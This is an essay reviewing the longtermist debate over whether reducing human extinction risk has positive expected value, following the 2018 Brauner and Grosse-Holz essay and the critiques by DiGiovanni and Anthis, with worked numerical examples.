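# How Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for reducing extinction risk was received in the longtermist debate

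## What the 2018 essay argued and how its first readers answered

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a primary moral concern. Many longtermists conclude that people should work on reducing the risk of human extinction, for instance by guarding against engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Humanity's descendants could live for millions of years in enormous numbers, and extinction would prevent those lives. But this reasoning holds only if that future would be good. It might contain more suffering than happiness, and people who expected that would need another reason to prevent extinction.

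Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, tried to judge, all things considered, whether reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. They published the essay in December 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization in that movement, funded the work, but they presented the views as their own. Brauner conceived the essay and its arguments, and both structured and wrote it.

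The expected value in the title is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. It can be negative. For example, a 60% chance of a future worth 10 and a 40% chance of one worth −20 have an expected value of −2. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all the expected value or disvalue lies in space colonization, the spread of humans or their successors beyond Earth, because those scenarios contain the most beings. They judge actions by their consequences, and for much of the essay they add up the welfare of every sentient being, whenever it lives.

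Moral views differ on how to add up the value of a future. On the symmetric total view, a future's value is its total happiness minus its total suffering, with both weighted equally. Suffering-focused views, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz call "disvalue-focused", give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. They meant to cover both. Their standard is a person's reflected preferences, meaning what that person would want after idealized reflection with better information.

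### Extrapolating from today's world

The crudest forecast assumes that humanity spreads to other planets as it is now, animals included. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this future would probably be positive for humans. Surveys find most people fairly content, and technology may improve lives further, although people can call a life worth living even when it contains more suffering than happiness. Factory farms hold 93% of farmed animals, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate, and conditions there are probably so bad that the animals would be better off never having existed. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect factory farming to shrink or become less cruel.

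Wild animals are the hard case because there are so many of them. Insects and spiders outnumber humans by between 100 million and 10 billion to one, according to the essay's figures. Most small species produce far more young than can survive, so a typical life is short and ends painfully. Whether this suffering outweighs human happiness depends on how much moral weight each small animal has compared with a human.

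Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled the value of a future with space colonization and found that its sign depended on how they weighted different beings. The value was positive when they weighted beings by neuron count and negative when they used the square root of neuron count. An animal with a million times as many neurons as another counts a million times as much under the first rule but only a thousand times as much under the second, so the square root gives happy humans less weight relative to suffering wild animals. Several other inputs were low-confidence guesses, including the welfare of insects and the chance that humanity will one day improve wild animals' lives, and changing them could flip the sign again. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that extrapolation leaves the question open, which seems right. The model is more useful for showing how much the result depends on the weighting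 rule than for either result.

### What future agents will want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz next set aside the details of present-day life and consider what powerful future agents will care about. These agents' preferences could be parallel to our reflected preferences (they value what we would value), anti-parallel (they value exactly what we would find bad), or orthogonal (they care about things that leave us indifferent). Brauner and Grosse-Holz think parallel and orthogonal preferences are both likely and anti-parallel ones are not, because the exact opposite of our values is a tiny part of the vast range of things an agent could want. Their example of orthogonal preferences is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips. It has no aversion to flourishing life, just as people have none to paperclips.

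Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that an agent without hostile aims can still do terrible harm, as factory farming does to animals even though nobody invented it to hurt them. They note that some of the most discussed s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomically large scale) are also side effects. The rarity of anti-parallel values (those opposed to ours) is therefore limited evidence about how much harm to expect unless one also knows how large the side effects will be.

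The essay separates powerful agents from powerless beings. It expects the agents to do well, since they will have good tools for getting what they want and good reasons to cooperate. The powerless beings include what the essay calls sentient "tools", such as animals farmed for meat or digital minds created to perform tasks. These could far outnumber the agents. The authors assume that if the agents don't care about them, the effects on their welfare are "in expectation random."

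Some agents might also deliberately create powerless minds built for extreme happiness or extreme suffering. This second group could matter more than minds built for work because it would yield much more welfare, good or bad, per unit of resources. Since benevolence seems more common than sadism, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far more resources to go into the happy minds. They explain in a footnote that their judgment rests on the fairly good futures containing more net value than the fairly bad ones contain net disvalue, and they do not claim that most futures will be good.

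Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that space colonization looks positive from "the majority, but not overwhelming majority" of welfarist views. They give little weight to option value, the value of leaving the decision about colonization to better-informed descendants. They also list questions they could not answer, including how good or bad a neglected digital mind's life would be by default. This is a large gap, because their optimistic conclusion requires deliberate good to outweigh careless harm, and they measure neither.

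### What happens if humanity dies out

Up to this point the authors assume that a universe without humans stays empty of anything that matters. In part 2 they drop the assumption. After human extinction another species might evolve on Earth, build a technological civilization and colonize space. Extraterrestrials might do so too, or an AI that had escaped human control. The authors expect such colonizers to be worse than humans by our lights, because our reflected preferences probably depend in part on human culture and human brains. (Several people who read a draft told them that they expected their own reflected preferences to be independent of anything specifically human.)

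This matters most to pessimists, because people who think human colonization would be bad, and who share the authors' ranking, should think colonization by someone else even worse. For optimists, the effect can go either way, since an alien civilization might still be good, just less so than a human one.

Part 2 also raises the prospect of cosmic rescue, in which human descendants relieve any suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe or beyond it. The candidates for rescue are strange: fundamental physics, if it warrants moral concern, or beings outside a simulation, if we turn out to live in one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely mostly on discoveries nobody has yet imagined, and point out that people have repeatedly come to care about things their ancestors ignored. Cosmic rescue gives even a suffering-focused reader a reason to value human survival, and they roughly estimate that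 the suffering relieved could exceed the new suffering that colonization creates.

### What the efforts do besides preventing extinction

Efforts to reduce extinction risk also have other effects, which the argument must consider. A pandemic or a nuclear war is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people and wreck societies than to kill everyone, so work against such threats mostly prevents disasters from which humanity would recover.

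Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that these recoverable disasters matter even over millions of years, because survivors might develop dangerous technologies in an arms race or rebuild with worse values. They take the second point from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argues that the present looks like an unusually promising period of social progress, and that nobody understands its causes well enough to be confident it would resume. They also cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees and would treat a successful rebuilding as recovering most of civilization's altruistic potential. By their rough estimate, preventing such disasters has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction.

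The other side benefit is cooperation. Efforts against extinction often involve treaties, shared disease monitoring and more careful decisions by governments, and a more peaceful world is less likely to end up in its worst futures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that narrowly targeted projects are probably more neglected, and so more promising against extinction, but do less for peace and coordination. A funder who finds the first two parts unpersuasive and relies on this one would therefore favor broad work on global stability over specialized projects.

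Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to prevent extinction from non-AI causes are "robustly positive" in expectation, ranging from roughly neutral on some moral views to extremely positive on others. The most skeptical reader they can imagine is strongly suffering-focused, very sure of those values, and at odds with most of humanity. They think such a reader would find targeted efforts "somewhat unexciting or neutral."

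One of their footnotes suggests that the range should extend lower. It quotes Brian Tomasik, a suffering-focused writer who had commented on the draft, as no longer supporting efforts against existential risks other than those from AI. Lukas Gloor, another commenter, allowed that some such efforts might be negative from a purely suffering-focused perspective. These are only judgments, but both commenters held the views that Brauner and Grosse-Holz were trying to accommodate.

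The essay concludes more modestly that preventing extinction is urgent and seems to offer a lot of leverage, so it should be a key part of what longtermists fund, alongside work to improve the future in other ways. Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't say how large that part should be.

### The first exchanges on the forum

Jacy Reese Anthis was among the first to object. Anthis was then working at the Sentience Institute on moral circle expansion (extending moral concern to more kinds of beings, such as animals and digital minds) and had already published a forum post with many arguments against the essay's conclusion. Anthis called it a viable argument that our descendants are unlikely to value what we disvalue, but wrote that other considerations outweighed it.

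Brauner had read that post, but only after a self-imposed deadline for adding sources to an essay that was already too long. In the reply, Brauner conceded being more confident that reducing extinction risk is positive than that it is the best thing to work on, and thought that moral circle expansion might well be more promising. Brauner also did not find the argument from future agents' values very strong on its own, and was persuaded more by three others, in descending order of relevance: cosmic rescue, the long-term damage from recoverable catastrophes, and the possibility that another civilization would be worse than ours.

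Anthis then complained that the essay neglected the most disputed arguments in favor of less important ones, and asked Brauner to write up the disputed ones. Brauner linked to where all three arguments already appeared in parts 2 and 3, and asked whether they were talking about the same ones. Anthis had meant the arguments in Anthis's own post. The exchange ended once this was cleared up, without a reply to those arguments.

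A commenter whom Brauner addressed as Michael asked whether the premise that side effects on sentient tools are "in expectation random" meant that they average out to zero. Brauner confirmed that it did. Michael thought the average was more likely negative. He pointed to chickens, which suffer confinement, disease and breeding that causes chronic pain because humans are indifferent to them. He suggested that digital minds could suffer too if their makers designed them for one set of conditions and then worked them in harsher ones.

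Brauner answered that the right comparison is between a tool's whole existence and no tool at all, that a life in harsh conditions could still be worth living, and that we know very little about how anyone will use such minds. Michael replied that one could just as well set zero at the conditions the tools were designed for, so harsher use would push the average below zero. Michael's point seems stronger, because ignorance justifies a wide range of estimates but doesn't settle where the middle of the range should be.

 

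Brauner called these "very good points" and agreed that a reader could easily come to a different conclusion about this part of the essay. But Brauner had never given much weight to part 1.2, the argument from future agents' values, and added that the value of the future differs from the value of reducing extinction risk.

### Two different quantities

The distinction is a subtraction, which the authors set out in a footnote:

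value of preventing extinction = value of the human future − value of what follows extinction

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a human future would hold 40 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, for a net value of −20. If the universe would otherwise stay empty, extinction is worth 0 and preventing it is worth −20. But suppose there is a 60% chance that another civilization colonizes space after humans die out, and that its future would hold 20 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, for a net value of −40. Extinction is then worth 0.6 × −40 = −24, so preventing it is worth −20 − (−24) = +4, even though the human future is no better than before.

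The footnote gives the general form. Write V and D for the happiness and suffering in the human future, and p for the chance that someone else colonizes space. Let a be the size of the other civilization's total (happiness plus suffering) relative to the human total, and r the factor by which its ratio of happiness to suffering is worse than ours. Both a and r lie between 0 and 1. Then:

value of what follows extinction = p × a × (V + D) × (rV/D − 1) / (rV/D + 1)

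In the example, a is 0.8 and r is 0.5. For a pessimist, V is smaller than D, so the result is always negative (or zero, if nobody else would come), and preventing extinction always looks less bad than it first did, though it may still look bad. If the human future were all suffering (0 units of value against 100 of suffering), the same p and a would make extinction worth −48 and preventing it worth −52. The argument can persuade mild pessimists, but the bleaker the human future, the less room there is for an alternative to be worse.

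Efforts to reduce extinction risk also have side effects. Suppose an effort lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and preventing extinction is worth −20 units. The effort loses 0.2 units by making extinction less likely, but it is still worth making if its effects on recoverable catastrophes and cooperation are worth more than 0.2 units. An argument that the future will probably be bad therefore doesn't by itself refute the claim in the essay's title. A critic also has to say what would happen without humans and what else the efforts achieve.

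Still, Brauner could not set part 1.2 aside as easily as the reply to Michael suggests. The cosmic rescue argument, which Brauner ranked first among the stronger arguments, relies on a premise from part 1.2 that future agents' values will be closer to ours than to the opposite of ours, so they would relieve the suffering they found. Another footnote adds the assumption that what those agents do for their own ends will, on average, leave the beings already out there no better or worse off. That is close to the assumption Michael had just disputed. The arguments about recoverable catastrophes and cooperation depend much less on part 1.2.

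### Other comments and later remarks

One reader, addressed as David, worried that human values conflict so badly that maximizing any one of them would be disastrous according to the others. If a third of humanity prized liberty, a third reward and a third pure bliss, then two-thirds could consider a universe filled with any one of these worse than extinction. The reply was that such factions would gain a great deal from compromise. David agreed, but doubted that any stable mechanism would hold them to it. Another reader asked about efforts that backfire, such as public research on cooling the planet with aerosols, which might draw reckless governments to the technology. The answer was a joking "Seems bad?" with no analysis, although the question bears directly on a claim about efforts and their side effects.

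A later reviewer on the forum called the essay "one of the best public analyses of an important question." The reviewer disclosed having helped fund the work and given feedback on it, and had not reread it for the review, so the praise is some evidence of the essay's standing but less useful as an independent assessment.

Two years after publication, a commenter named Michael asked how the conclusions would change if future people mostly followed moral rules instead of maximizing welfare, or saw no reason to create happy beings. Brauner (JB in *All of JB's Comments + Replies*) had not worked in the area since and answered from memory that most of the arguments would still hold and that none required future agents to create large numbers of happy beings. That is mostly fair for parts 2 and 3, but it fits part 1.2 poorly, because much of the expected value there comes from minds created to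 be happy.

No reply recognizably by Grosse-Holz appears in these discussions. Brauner continued to welcome criticism. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues set out to argue against the essay, and when they published their response, Brauner, writing as JB, called its subject a "pretty crucial assumption" among longtermists that was still "relatively underexplored."

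## DiGiovanni's 2021 critique from suffering-focused ethics

Anthony DiGiovanni published the most detailed reply to the essay in 2021. DiGiovanni shares much of its starting point, agreeing that the far future matters, that reflected preferences are a reasonable standard, and that actions should be judged by their effects on sentient beings. DiGiovanni also accepts that reducing extinction risk is probably positive on views like classical utilitarianism, which recognize one kind of value and give suffering little or no extra weight. But DiGiovanni objects to the stronger wording near the end of the essay, where Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the expected value "robustly positive." A robust claim should hold across different moral views. DiGiovanni thinks this one doesn't, and that longtermists therefore have better options, such as reducing s-risks.

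DiGiovanni reads the essay as resting at least partly on the symmetric total view. This reading fits part 1 better than the rest, since much of parts 2 and 3 is written for readers who reject symmetry. A case against symmetry therefore weakens part 1, but the later arguments need separate answers, which DiGiovanni also tries to give.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The moral argument starts from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a problem that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described in 2003. Imagine a world of one billion people, each with 100 units of happiness and no suffering, for a total of 100 billion. In a second world, ten billion people experience nothing but suffering, at −100 each, while two trillion others have lives barely worth living, at +1 each. The second world's total is −1,000 billion + 2,000 billion = 1,000 billion, so the symmetric total view ranks it far above the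 first. However happy the first world is and however terrible the worst lives in the second, enough barely good lives will make the second world's total higher.

DiGiovanni thinks this result violates a very plausible principle, the Perfection Dominance Principle. It holds that a world with no suffering, where everyone is arbitrarily happy, is no worse than any world containing arbitrarily many beings who experience only arbitrarily great suffering, regardless of who else lives in the second world. The happiness, the suffering and the number of sufferers need only reach some finite level, not an infinite one. When a commenter asked what the principle required, DiGiovanni explained that the badly off must have lives of pure suffering, so someone could accept it and still approve of creating lives that contain much suffering and even more happiness.

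Giving suffering modestly more weight than happiness doesn't solve the problem. If suffering counts ten times as much, ten times as many barely good lives produce the same result. DiGiovanni therefore defends stronger views, on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering.

On the views DiGiovanni defends, every being who will ever live counts, and an outcome keeps getting worse as the number of miserable beings grows. These views differ from the symmetric total view only in that happiness elsewhere cannot cancel the worst suffering. A longtermist can therefore reject symmetry without caring any less about future beings, and without adopting a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On person-affecting views, creating new people is usually neutral, and many longtermists reject these views because of their logical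 problems, such as circular rankings of outcomes.

### Objections to the moral argument

If experiences are what matter, and it makes no deep difference who has them, the principle seems to extend to suffering spread very thinly. A far larger blissful world in which enough beings each feel a pinprick could then be no better than a smaller blissful one. DiGiovanni answers that symmetric views have the mirror-image problem, since on those views enough brief, slight pleasures can outweigh torture. A suffering-focused view can also avoid the pinprick implication by giving this special status only to intense suffering.

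If no happiness can outweigh one extremely bad experience, as that solution holds, a mediocre world seems preferable to a near-utopia with the tiniest chance of such an experience. DiGiovanni replies that tiny probabilities can also dominate under the symmetric total view, where a world of pure agony can be better than a wonderful one if the first includes a minute chance of some sufficiently great joy. Both views therefore have this problem, but that doesn't make the suffering-focused one easier to accept.

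Another common charge is that people reject these trades only because they can't imagine how much happiness they would gain. DiGiovanni lists biases that push the other way. Evolution favors creatures that think life is worth living, pessimism carries a social penalty, and people may prize pleasures that mainly relieve or distract from distress. A footnote adds biases that favor DiGiovanni's own side, including one that arises because humans have so far known deeper suffering than happiness. These biases are reasons to distrust intuitions in general, and it is hard to see how they would settle which ones to trust.

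A defender of symmetry has a more troublesome answer: the Very Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant mainly because the good lives in it are barely good. If those lives were wonderful, and there were a thousand for each terrible one, many people would find the trade easier to accept. DiGiovanni concedes in a footnote that a version with more intense happiness may worry such readers less. Yet the futures DiGiovanni fears are closer to this version, with astronomical numbers of miserable beings, many more whose lives are neutral or happy, and perhaps "a great utopia elsewhere." Condemning those futures requires the full Perfection Dominance Principle or something like it, and a reader can reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion without accepting such a principle.

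The principle also doesn't directly apply to extinction, because it compares a terrible world with a perfect one, whereas extinction may leave an empty one. DiGiovanni therefore needs the further claim that happiness can't make up for intense suffering even when the alternative is an empty world. The stronger suffering-focused views include that claim.

DiGiovanni falls back on moral uncertainty. Arrhenius proved that five attractive principles about populations can't all be true. Symmetric views reject one, and suffering-focused views reject another (roughly, that enough very good lives can make up for one slightly bad life). DiGiovanni infers that nobody should be very confident in either kind of view. A commenter pointed out that the proof assumes one can get from a very good life to a very bad one in a finite number of small steps. Without that assumption, a total view can satisfy all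 five principles by ranking great goods above any quantity of slight ones. Such a view avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion and still lets great happiness outweigh great suffering, so it offers an alternative to DiGiovanni's position.

### Complex value and simple suffering

The next argument is meant for readers who aren't suffering-focused. Many longtermists believe that value is complex, meaning that a really good future needs many things together, perhaps freedom, friendship, knowledge and beauty as well as happiness, and loses most of its worth if some are missing. Suffering seems able to make a future very bad without any such combination. DiGiovanni borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which a world of intense mindless pleasure is good but not very good, while a world of intense physical pain is vastly worse than nothing.

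If both claims are right, good futures are hard to create and bad ones are easy. Suppose, for illustration, that one future in ten is ideal and worth 100, and the other nine have little complex value and enough suffering to be worth −8 each. The expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 8 = +2.8. If the ordinary futures are worth −12 instead, it falls to −0.8. The essay's optimism can hold even if most futures aren't good, as long as the good ones outweigh the bad, and DiGiovanni challenges the claim that they do.

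DiGiovanni supports the argument by noting that many believers in complex value would refuse a life in Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that supplies any experience the user wants. They would presumably not be satisfied by easily produced simulated bliss either. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, that the expected value could still be positive if the ideal futures are good enough, and that the argument is weaker for anyone who thinks simple pleasure cancels simple pain. The argument lowers the estimated value of the human future but doesn't establish whether that value is positive or negative, and it doesn't yet address what would follow extinction.

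### Whether other colonizers would be worse

Brauner and Grosse-Holz had argued that pessimists should dread colonization by somebody else even more than colonization by humans. DiGiovanni works out how much worse it would have to be. Let B be the badness of human colonization, p the chance that others colonize space after human extinction, and x the factor by which their colonization is worse. Preventing extinction then costs B and avoids an expected p × x × B, so it is worthwhile only if:

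x > 1/p

If p is 0.2, colonization by others must be more than five times as bad as colonization by humans. If p is 0.3, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed, it must be more than about 3.3 times as bad.

These figures are hard to reach under the essay's own model. In the earlier example, the human future has 40 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, a net value of −20. At p = 0.2, the other civilization's future must be worse than −100. But the model assumes that the other civilization's happiness and suffering together come to no more than the human total, here 100 units, so even a future of pure suffering would only break even. A reader who counted only suffering would compare 60 units with at most 100, so x would be below 1.7.

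DiGiovanni thinks the threshold is somewhat higher. Aside from AI, any successors from Earth would presumably need millions of years to evolve, and aliens might take billions, so they would reach less of space than humans could. If x measures badness per region and they reach half as much of space as humans would, the threshold for x is 2/p, or 10 when p is 0.2. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also allow for late arrival, by suggesting a lower p.

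Nobody knows the value of x. Humans have extended moral concern beyond the tribe and partly to animals, but they have also built factory farms and committed genocide, and they are the only possible space colonizers anyone has observed. Aliens may lack impartial concern for others if it is a cultural accident, or have about as much as we do if it tends to arise from cooperation and reflection. DiGiovanni concludes that the evidence doesn't robustly support x > 1/p, and acknowledges that Brauner and Grosse-Holz never claimed it did. They claimed only that preventing extinction should look less bad to pessimists, which is consistent with the condition.

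### Cosmic rescue with a different guess

A footnote to part 2.2 of the essay contains the rough estimate for cosmic rescue. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 20% chance that, with more insight, we would find the universe already full of things we care about. In that case, they suppose, future agents would spend 25% of their altruistic resources on relieving existing suffering. They also assume 40 times as much altruistic effort as anti-altruistic effort, meaning effort toward the opposite of what we would want. New happiness counts for nothing in this calculation, because it is for suffering-focused readers. As shares of all the resources spent on either kind of effort:

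suffering created = 1/40 = 2.5%

suffering relieved = 0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) ≈ 4.9%

Brauner and Grosse-Holz round the second figure to 5% and conclude that humanity would relieve twice as much suffering as it created. DiGiovanni accepts every step except the ratio of 40:1, and thinks 10:1 is the most one could justify. With that ratio, the same formulas imply that humanity would create more suffering than it relieved.

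| Altruistic to anti-altruistic effort | Suffering created | Suffering relieved |
|---|---|---|
| 40:1 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 20:1 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 10:1 | 10.0% | 4.5% |

The result changes sign near 20:1. It is just as sensitive to the other guesses. If the 20% chance were 10%, relief would fall to about 2.4%, slightly less than the suffering created, even at 40:1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz called their inputs "wild guesses" and the result an upper bound, since the universe might not contain that much suffering to relieve.

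DiGiovanni argues that the ratio is lower because the agents who spread most successfully will probably favor the spread of life, and their attempts to help may create more sufferers. Better-informed descendants might share this preference, since any surviving civilization is likely to have inherited it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had suggested that evolution could favor patient agents, who might be altruists, but agents with no altruistic values, such as a paperclip maximizer, can also be patient.

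This reasoning concerns side effects more than deliberate cruelty, so it fits awkwardly into the ratio. The estimate includes suffering that agents create on purpose but omits suffering that results from their ordinary pursuits, such as the use of sentient tools. A suffering-focused reader has good reason to object to that omission, whatever the ratio is. DiGiovanni nevertheless agrees that the possibility of cosmic rescue makes preventing extinction look better.

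### Wild animals on a million planets

DiGiovanni thinks one of the best reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive is that it might improve the lives of wild animals. Only humans or their successors seem likely to use technology to do this, and without them wild animals on Earth would keep suffering. But DiGiovanni doubts that people would do this by default, because it would take a large coordinated effort and many people, including many ethical vegans, object to intervening in nature.

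Humans might also take wildlife with them, or simulate it. DiGiovanni supposes a 0.0001% chance of wildlife on a million Earth-sized planets:

0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 Earth's worth of wildlife in expectation

Human extinction would leave one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering. Survival would add one expected Earth's worth elsewhere to any that remained on Earth, so DiGiovanni concludes that survival is worse for wild animals. This conclusion holds only if the new wildlife would suffer about as much as Earth's and for about as long, and if nobody else would spread wildlife after humans are gone. DiGiovanni considers a million planets a conservative figure, given the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies.

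The conclusion also requires a reason to think that humans are more likely to spread wildlife than to rescue it, or would spread it on a larger scale. Without one, the same multiplication gives one Earth's worth of *relief* from a 0.0001% chance that humans end wild suffering on a million planets where it already exists. DiGiovanni's remarks about resistance to intervention provide such a reason, and the argument depends more on them than on the arithmetic.

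### Catastrophes and cooperation

DiGiovanni concedes the most on part 3 of the essay, which covers the side effects of extinction-focused work. The critique accepts that a recoverable catastrophe could leave survivors with worse values and less cooperation, and DiGiovanni thinks that preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage cooperation is potentially promising even for suffering-focused people. The reservation is that such catastrophes might also make space colonization slightly less likely, which counts in their favor if colonization would be terrible. DiGiovanni also grants that the benefits of treaties and coordination support the essay's thesis.

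DiGiovanni's main reply is that people who want more cooperation, or fewer recoverable disasters, should usually work on those goals directly. That is sensible advice for a funder, but these side benefits of reducing extinction risk still count toward Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim, even if another project could achieve them for less money. Neither text compares the benefits numerically with the expected harm of colonization.

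### Moral uncertainty

Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat uncertainty about ethics as a point in favor of survival, partly because later generations could learn more and act on what they learn. DiGiovanni thinks the effect of this uncertainty depends on the view a person starts with. Giving other views some weight should move someone firmly committed to a suffering-focused view toward preventing extinction, but it should move someone with a symmetric view away from it. DiGiovanni thinks more effective altruists start from a symmetric view.

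Some longtermists argue that the total view should dominate under uncertainty, even if one finds it unlikely, because so much is at stake on that view in a huge future. DiGiovanni points out that the stakes grow just as fast on a suffering-focused total view. Suppose a person gives 80% credence to a view on which survival is worth +10 and 20% to one on which it is worth −60. The credence-weighted value of survival is then 8 − 12 = −4. But there is no agreed way to put two moral theories on one scale, a problem DiGiovanni acknowledges for views that rank some suffering above everything else. DiGiovanni also rejects the inference that a tiny credence in such a view should decide everything.

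Uncertainty about the future's value can also weaken the case for preventing extinction without implying that prevention does more harm than good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint on ignorance about whether the long-term future is good on net, concludes that a strong form of this ignorance makes existential risk reduction less cost-effective than certain global health charities. This conclusion about priorities is close to DiGiovanni's own practical recommendation.

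DiGiovanni nonetheless argues strongly against raising the risk of extinction, because disruptive or violent attempts would discredit the work of reducing suffering, betray people who hold other values, and possibly cause catastrophes short of extinction. DiGiovanni also cites moral uncertainty and common sense. DiGiovanni holds that people may decline to work on preventing extinction, which most duty-based ethics would permit, but should look for projects that people with different values can support.

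### The discussion that followed

DiGiovanni praised Brauner and Grosse-Holz for presenting evidence even-handedly in several sections, particularly on animal suffering and s-risks. None of the ten comments under the critique is identifiably from either of them.

In the liveliest exchange, one commenter suggested that alien civilizations determined to spread life whatever its quality would claim more of space than compassionate ones, which might hold back. The typical colonizer would then be worse than the typical civilization, which raises x and helps the essay's case. DiGiovanni found this reasonable but countered that evolution may not produce beings who care about spreading life above all else, and that a single power with other aims might take control of a civilization.

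Another commenter worried that if humanity survived and met such aliens, the two might fight over territory, or the aliens might threaten to torture beings whom humans care about. The first commenter agreed and added that compassion could make humans easier to threaten, so a universe left to indifferent aliens might contain less suffering. The 1/p condition leaves out this risk because it compares human colonization with colonization by others, without considering encounters between them. Including it would make the condition still harder to meet, though nobody in the thread tried to estimate by how much.

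## Anthis's 2022 essay and the weighing of arguments for and against

DiGiovanni answered the 2018 essay one argument at a time, while Jacy Reese Anthis tried to put all the arguments in one table. Anthis had complained in the first forum comments that the essay neglected the most disputed arguments. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) lists and scores 23 arguments about the expected value of "human expansion", meaning human survival and space colonization together. Anthis concludes that this value is "not highly positive."

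Anthis treats the value of the future as the sum of how good existence is for each being at each moment. Population risks could reduce the number of beings who will exist, and extinction is the most extreme of these risks. Quality risks, which include s-risks, could make those beings' lives worse. Anthis wants longtermists to move some resources from reducing population risks to reducing quality risks.

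### The charge against the 2018 essay

Anthis writes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz failed to consider many of the arguments on the topic, and cites DiGiovanni's critique as a rebuttal. Anthis makes a similar complaint about a chapter of *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill that was then about to appear. In Anthis's view, these writings concentrate on three arguments:

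- When people impose their will on the world, they tend to produce more good than bad.
- Factory farming and wild-animal suffering, the largest sources of suffering today, may or may not persist into the far future.
- Moral theories disagree about how to value lives, and especially about whether creating happy beings is good.

Anthis considers all three important but thinks they cover only a small part of the available evidence, and acknowledges that some of the authors would disagree. Brauner and DiGiovanni are among the 25 people Anthis thanks for feedback, but this doesn't show what either thought of the criticism.

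The essay by Brauner and Grosse-Holz covers much more than these three arguments, as a sample from Anthis's table shows.

| Argument in Anthis's table | Treatment in the 2018 essay |
|---|---|
| Historical progress | Part 1.1, on declining violence and growing cooperation |
| Good values through evolution | Appendix 2, on whether natural selection would eliminate altruism |
| Harm that people intend | Part 1.2, on sadism, hatred and revenge |
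| Beings who can suffer but have no power | Part 1.2, on sentient "tools" |
| What happens without humans | All of part 2 |
| Recovery from near-extinction | Part 3.1, on recoverable catastrophes |
| Threats | A passing mention of "strategic reasons" for creating suffering minds |
| Suffering is simpler to produce than value | No discussion in the main text |

So the charge is mostly wrong as a claim about which arguments were covered. Anthis's list of three even omits cosmic rescue and the other arguments that Brauner found most persuasive.

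Anthis's better complaint is about method: Brauner and Grosse-Holz often give an argument only a sentence or two, and a reader can't tell how much each one contributed to their final judgment. Anthis thinks effective altruists had never weighed the arguments systematically, and offers the table as a way to start doing so.

### How the table works

Six of the arguments favor a positive expected value, six favor a negative one, and 11 could go either way. Anthis lists supporting points and counterarguments under most of them. For example, disvalue might come from threats, because an agent could threaten to torture many simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over resources. But agents might commit in advance to ignoring threats, and a threat can succeed without being carried out.

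Some arguments come in opposing pairs. There is reason for optimism if most future beings who can suffer can also protect their own interests, since they can leave bad situations, and reason for pessimism if most of them are powerless. The same fact can also support both sides. Factory farming might suggest that people usually mean well and do great harm mainly by accident, or that they knowingly accept harm they could stop.

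The arguments overlap, so adding up their scores could count the same evidence twice. To avoid this, Anthis divides each piece of evidence among the arguments it supports. In a forum reply, Anthis gave the example of a war that counts as −8 overall. If historical harms account for 75% of that score and harmful intentions for 25%, the war adds −6 to the first argument and −2 to the second.

### What the scores add up to

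A positive score means evidence that the expected value is positive, and a negative score means evidence that it is negative. The scores are intuitive judgments, which Anthis doesn't explain individually. They add up to −7.

Anthis also tried reading each score as a power of two, assuming that arguments in this field tend to differ in strength by doublings. A score of 1 then counts as 2, and a score of 10 counts as 2^10 = 1,024. The result is −410, which Anthis calls a mean but which seems to be a total. Doubling makes a score of 10 worth 32 scores of 5, rather than two as in the simple sum, so a few strong arguments can decide the result.

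The doubling total also depends on how the table divides the evidence. An argument scored −8 counts as −256. If one splits it into two arguments scored −6 and −2, they count as −64 and −4, or −68 together. Anthis acknowledges that a different division could change this total but not the simple sum.

Anthis combined these scores, and other people's estimates, in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages are how often each result came up across methods and scorers, not probabilities that the future will be good or bad.

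A more serious problem is that the scores measure the strength of the evidence, while expected value also depends on how good or bad the outcomes would be. Suppose one future has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −1, for an expected value of 0.8. Another has a 55% chance of being worth 100 and a 45% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 10, much higher than the first, even though the evidence for a good outcome is much weaker. A total near zero in Anthis's table therefore doesn't show that the expected value of the future is near zero. Anthis includes the scale of possible good and bad outcomes as one of the 23 arguments, but that only adds another score to the total. Anthis suggests turning the scores into probability distributions in future work, which could help.

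### Why the conclusion is only "not highly positive"

Most of these totals are negative, but Anthis doesn't conclude that the future will probably be bad. One reason, Anthis wrote in a forum reply, is that the estimates are easy to flip between negative and positive. Anthis also splits the difference with people who disagree, and advises readers to take all such estimates with "golf balls of salt."

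The modest conclusion is enough for Anthis's purpose, since Anthis believes that the expected value must be highly positive to justify *prioritizing* extinction risk, because longtermists have other promising options and should sometimes treat estimates close to zero as zero.

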